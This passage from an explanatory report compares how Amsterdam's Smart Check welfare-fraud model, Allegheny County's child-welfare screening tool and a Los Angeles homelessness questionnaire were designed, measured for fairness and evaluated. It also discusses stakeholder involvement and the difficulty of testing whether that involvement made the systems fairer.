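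The council influenced the model's inputs, but it had asked the city to abandon the model, and the city did not. Someone who read only the shorter city page would think the council had helped to improve the model and would not learn that it had opposed it. The council's distrust was not unusual, since claimants in Dong and colleagues' surveys were less willing than other people to let AI decide. The published accounts don't compare Smart Check with and without age as an input, so it is unknown whether removing age made the model fairer.

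### How Amsterdam measured fairness

Amsterdam officials wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups, so they calculated the share of applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
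| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

If not being flagged is the favourable decision, the demographic parity ratio is 0.72 and the equal opportunity difference is 0.18. By the last measure in the table, though, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a larger share of their flags were wrong.

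By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were non-Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. The figures differ because the labels classed about 60% of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, which left fewer non-Dutch people whom the model could wrongly flag. The city acknowledged that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of foreigners, the measure would have hidden part of the harm.

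### Bias that changed direction

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model.

| | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
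| First model | Men (14% more often than women), non-Dutch nationals (30% more often than Dutch nationals) and people with a non-Western nationality (nearly twice as often as those with a Western one) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants were worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of about 50 cases worth investigating. Adjusting the remaining cases in the opposite direction makes their totals equal too. The model is then less likely to treat inputs associated with a non-Western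 nationality as signs of fraud.

The correction covered only nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against a smaller group, such as women with a migration background. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened this gap, which the city had not checked.

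Before the pilot, the results looked good. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and staff checked each flag before starting an investigation.

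Lighthouse Reports says the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. According to Open Research Amsterdam's summary of the city's final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because if investigations increase and the share that find a problem stays the same, more people must be wrongly investigated. The city could not settle the question by comparing both methods on the same applications, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first decision during the pilot.

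"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the results on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 30.

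The model's threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have prevented the excess investigations, but finds it harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

In November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The following April, elected councillors, who had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, agreed to end the project. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

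Open Research Amsterdam points out that the elected councillors shared the concerns of the claimants' Participation Council. But the city had continued for 20 months after the Participation Council told it to stop, so the pilot's results probably mattered more. Ending the pilot returned the decision to caseworkers, who, like the model in the pilot, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It is unclear whether this made the process fairer. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

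### Allegheny County's screening tool

In Allegheny County, call screeners decide whether a report about a child should lead to an investigation of the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to give a risk score from 1 to 20. Its first version predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores. The highest foster-care scores made investigation the default, although a supervisor could override it.

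The county seems to have consulted mainly professionals about the tool, both at its community meetings and elsewhere. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) mentions an ethical analysis by two researchers before launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. The best evidence on domain expertise is about the screeners, who used their expertise to judge individual reports after the tool was in place.

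Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced, assuming that an automated system would investigate every child who scored 15 or more. They calculated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under the automated system, but was 9 points when screeners made the decisions.

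The county later told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent them a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats all the calculations with the corrected data.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points | Demographic parity ratio |
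|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 0.86 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 0.64 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 0.88 |

The ratio treats avoiding an investigation as the favourable outcome, although an investigation can also lead to help. The main result still held with the corrected data, but the score alone went from being more accurate than the screeners (51.0% against 46.5%) to slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). The researchers no longer think they can tell from their data which is better.

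### How the screeners narrowed the gap

In the original data, the screeners declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children despite a high score. They investigated 13.1% of Black children and about 19.5% of white children despite a lower score. (The article gives the last figure as 29.5%, but its totals imply 19.5%.) Compared with following the score alone, their decisions lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about 9 percentage points and raised it for white children by about 2.

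Cheng and colleagues then watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Many thought the score was too high for families who had often used public services, because the county held more records about them than it would about a family with private insurance and a private therapist. In one case, a child scored 20 after a judge asked the agency to look into the family. The screener saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Another screener wanted to investigate despite a low score for a girl whose mother was allegedly withholding her psychiatric medicine.

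Five screeners took account of racial bias in who gets reported. One described a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The screener believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white. Others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

The screeners also disagreed with using repeat reports and foster care placement as proxy labels. A second report might come from a divorced parent taking revenge, and a child might enter foster care after a family conflict without any abuse. Screeners were more concerned with immediate safety, such as whether there was food in the fridge. The county had already built the tool by the time they questioned the labels, but its designers did drop repeat reports as a target in 2018.

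The interviews make it plausible that expertise narrowed the gap, but the figures alone don't prove it. In the original data, screeners departed from the score for about 36% of children. Reversing a random 36% of the score's decisions in each group would have cut the gap even further, from 20 points to

20 × (1 − 2 × 0.36) = 5.6 points.

The interviews also took place in 2021, three years after the decisions in the data, when screeners were using a newer version of the tool. The gap had been only 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so the screeners may have mostly kept making decisions as they had before.

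More experience does not seem to have helped further. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screeners, found that senior staff investigated more reports and followed the score less closely than newer colleagues did. It found no evidence that the effect of experience differed by the child's race. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an earlier Allegheny study, found that screeners' willingness to follow the score did not differ by race in a way that would have worsened existing injustices.

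### What the tool did to the screeners' own gap

Cheng and colleagues examined how human decisions changed the racial gap that the tool would have produced alone. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the tool's effect on the racial gap in people's decisions. They call Cheng and colleagues' comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the score to be used without human supervision.

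Using reports from 2010 to 2020, they found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For removals, they could use as a comparison group the allegations that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. A change that affected all families should have appeared in those cases too.

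The reductions were mostly among high-risk reports, where the tool makes investigation the default. This helps explain how a tool with a large racial gap could narrow the screeners' smaller one. Suppose a third of Black children and a fifth of white children have scores in the default range. Before the tool, screeners investigate 70% of these Black children and 50% of these white children. The default raises both figures to 80%. The overall investigation rate then rises by 3.3 percentage points for Black children and 6 points for white children, so the gap narrows by 2.7 points. It narrows because the agency investigates more white families, and no Black family is spared an investigation.

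Whether that is an improvement depends on whether those investigations were needed. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that both kinds of error fell for Black and white children, but they defined errors by whether a child was later removed from home, a standard the screeners had disputed. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in its success.

The two studies are compatible. Screeners may have prevented much of the disparity that the score alone would have produced, while the default reduced some of the screeners' inconsistency. The size of the second effect is less certain because Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show the gap falling by only 0.7 points after launch. Those figures, however, cover fewer years and do not adjust for other changes.

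### Los Angeles's homelessness questionnaire

Los Angeles has far fewer homes to offer than people who need them. Staff have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide who should come first. It scores a person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. In 2018 a local committee on Black people experiencing homelessness called for research into whether such questionnaires treated them unequally. Black people made up 9% of the area's population but 30% of its homeless population.

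CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes how researchers from several universities worked from 2020 to 2023 on a replacement triage tool for single adults. The project's community advisory board had 20 members, chosen from 47 applicants, and one of them co-chaired the board. About 73% had lived experience of homelessness and 59% provided homelessness services, so at least three in ten had done both. A separate planning group represented public agencies, funders and the committee that had asked for the research.

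The data scientists presented outcomes for the score to predict, all measurable from existing records, and the board and planning group helped choose "adverse events", such as jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death. The old score predicted these events not much better than a random guess. It also tended to give Black and Latino clients lower scores than white clients, even when the Black and Latino clients were more likely to come to harm.

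The researchers then used past answers to find a shorter set of questions and new weights. Board and planning group members thought an early version was too short and left out important subjects, so the researchers revised it. The final version has 19 questions instead of 35. The board rewrote most of them to make them clearer and less likely to bring back trauma or make people fear stigma. Members voted on alternative wordings and tested them in role-plays.

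They also told staff to stop using the questionnaire at a first meeting, to offer a break after difficult questions, and to ask whether the client would prefer a different interviewer. In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, clients were comfortable with the new wording, and case managers liked the shorter format.

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 19 |
| Racial bias in the score: Black clients | 5.9% | 0.7% |
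| Racial bias in the score: Latino clients | 3.2% | 0.2% |

A measure of accuracy also improved by 11%. These large improvements come from rescoring answers that people had already given to the old questions, so they show the effect of the new weights but not of the board's changes to wording and interview practices. If those changes make people more open about painful experiences, as the researchers expect, the same answer may no longer indicate the same level of risk, and the weights will need checking.

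The figures also do not separate the board's contribution from the data scientists'. The board probably influenced fairness most through the choice of target, which determined what counted as bias. But adverse events are a proxy for vulnerability too. A person who sleeps in a hidden place and never calls an ambulance could be very vulnerable and have no adverse events on record.

The researchers warn that fair scoring does not guarantee that housing is distributed fairly. Average scores can differ between groups even when the scoring is unbiased, so the researchers advise against setting a minimum score for eligibility. They also want local agencies to check regularly who receives housing. In August 2025, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* still described the VI-SPDAT as the questionnaire that many Los Angeles providers used. The measured improvement is therefore only in scores,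 and there is no evidence yet that more Black or Latino people got homes.

### The three systems side by side

| | Smart Check | Allegheny tool | Los Angeles questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant knowledge | Fraud investigators on the team; claimants and advocates on a council | Screeners who use the score | Board of people with lived experience and service providers |
| What they wanted | The council wanted the project to stop | More attention to immediate safety and the current report | A fairer score, clearer questions and more considerate interviews |
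| What changed because of them | Fewer inputs; no use of age | Decisions on individual reports | Target, questions and interview practice |
| Measured result | Gaps by nationality almost disappeared in tests, then reversed in use | Racial gap of 7.1 points, compared with 17.9 for the score alone | Racial bias in the score fell below 1% |
| Main weakness of the evidence | No parallel comparison with caseworkers | The score never made decisions alone | Past answers only |

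Los Angeles has the best figures, but they come from the weakest test. Amsterdam's Smart Check also looked fair when the city tried the reweighted model on past applications, and the new biases appeared only in the pilot. The Los Angeles score might do better in use, since its researchers spent three years on it and changed the target as well as the weights. But the fall from 5.9% to 0.7% doesn't prove that participation works, because Amsterdam had an equally encouraging result a few months before it abandoned Smart Check.

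The Los Angeles board also asked for something the researchers could provide, a better questionnaire, while Amsterdam's council wanted no model at all. The Allegheny screeners had the most direct influence on decisions, but they could correct the tool's errors only one family at a time.

### Measuring fairness after launch

Amsterdam may never learn that an application it did not investigate contained an error, just as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A decision can also change the outcome that a score predicts. In Allegheny County, a child is more likely to enter foster care after an investigation, because only the agency can remove a child. In Los Angeles, housing a person may prevent the hospital stay that the score predicted, so the better the housing works, the more the score will seem to overstate the person's risk.

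Comparing results before and after launch would attribute some changes to the new system that had other causes. In Los Angeles, for example, the pandemic altered housing priorities so much that the researchers used data from before 2020.

Random assignment can address much of this. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment that controlled which child protection decisions came with a risk score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Black children made up only 4% of the children involved with that agency, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so the result may not apply to a place like Allegheny County. The experiment also did not test the effect of involving people in the tool's design.

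None of these studies compares a deployed system built with experts or affected people to a similar one built without them. Comparing different places would not isolate the effect of their involvement. Allegheny County also replaced the VI-SPDAT, in 2020, and *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) examines how the change affected racial disparities. But the county's new tool uses administrative records instead of an interview, so any difference in outcomes from Los Angeles could come from the data, the housing supply or local rules.

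A proper trial would need many systems, because each system counts as one result however many people it scores. Suppose the demographic parity ratio varies between similar projects with a standard deviation of 0.1, and involvement raises it by 0.05 on average. A trial would then need about 63 systems built with involvement and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few governments build that many systems for the same purpose.

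The trial would also need to define involvement, which could mean three meetings or three years of work. If affected people could stop a project, the worst systems in the trial group that involved them might never launch. Comparing only launched systems would then overstate how much involvement improves a model, and would miss the harm people prevented by stopping the others.

One agency could run a smaller test in which two teams build models from the same records, but a board of claimants and caseworkers advises only one team. Both models would then score the same new applications without affecting anyone's benefits. Staff who did not know the scores would review a random sample, including applications that neither model had flagged. Amsterdam did part of this when its staff reinvestigated flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. The test could show whether the board's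 advice led to a fairer model, at least by the reviewers' standards, but not how caseworkers would use the scores, and it would not help a board that wanted neither model.
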